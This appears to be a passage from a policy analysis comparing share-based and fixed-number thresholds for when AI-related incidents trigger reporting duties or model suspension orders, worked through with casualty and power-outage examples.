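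The last case is the most uncomfortable, because 800 people die and neither clause applies. If the incidents had a common cause and began within the same month, the specimen would count them as one incident, but each town would still have only two deaths. Even if all 800 people had lived in one city of 100,000, they would be only 0.8% of its residents. A clause with a fixed number can cover harm this scattered if the law adds up related incidents, but a share-based clause can't.

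The whole clause also covers cases that the part clause does not. An accident that killed all 15 residents of a village would meet the whole clause but fall short of the part clause's minimum of 20 people. Neither clause would therefore be redundant, even if both led to the same duties.

### Would two sets of numbers be simpler?

Legislators could write two numerical tiers instead of a part clause. For instance, a developer might have to report any incident with more than 10 casualties, and the Secretary might be able to suspend a model after an incident with more than 50. The AI Kill Switch Act already uses a figure of 10 deaths, so the lower tier wouldn't be unusual.

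Setting two numerical thresholds is a strong alternative. The triggers stay distinct because an incident with 30 casualties will always meet the lower threshold and miss the higher one. Nobody has to choose a denominator or decide what "significant" means. The lower threshold would also cover the power failure, the town and the village of 15.

For deaths and injuries, the tiers make the specimen's part clause almost unnecessary. The clause requires at least 20 casualties in a town, so every incident that meets it would also meet a tier of more than 10. The only difference is that the tier also covers incidents the clause excludes, such as 11 casualties in Los Angeles. This hardly matters if the consequence is a report, but it matters more if the consequence is an order that takes a product away from people, because legislators may want to reserve such orders for disasters that leave a community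 unable to cope.

The case for a part clause is stronger when the harm is the loss of a service. Suppose the same power failure happens in mild weather and nobody dies. Shops close and people lose wages, but little property is damaged. A tier based on economic losses might cover it, but officials could need weeks to estimate those losses, while the power company would know within hours how many customers had no electricity.

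Supporters of tiers could answer by setting the threshold at a fixed number of customers, such as 100,000, but that number would be a different share of each state's customers. In a state with 15 million electricity customers, it is about 0.7%, and an ordinary storm could cut off more than that. In a state with 400,000 customers, a failure that cut off 80,000, a fifth of them, wouldn't reach the threshold. Lowering it to 40,000 would cover a failure that cut off a tenth of the smaller state's customers, but would produce even more reports about storms from the larger state, at least if an AI model had played some part in the outages.

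The choice between a share and a fixed number depends partly on who is legislating. A single state can convert 10% of its electricity customers into a number and update it every few years, which would be simpler than a part clause and nearly as good. Congress would be writing one rule for states of very different sizes, so a share works better than any single number.
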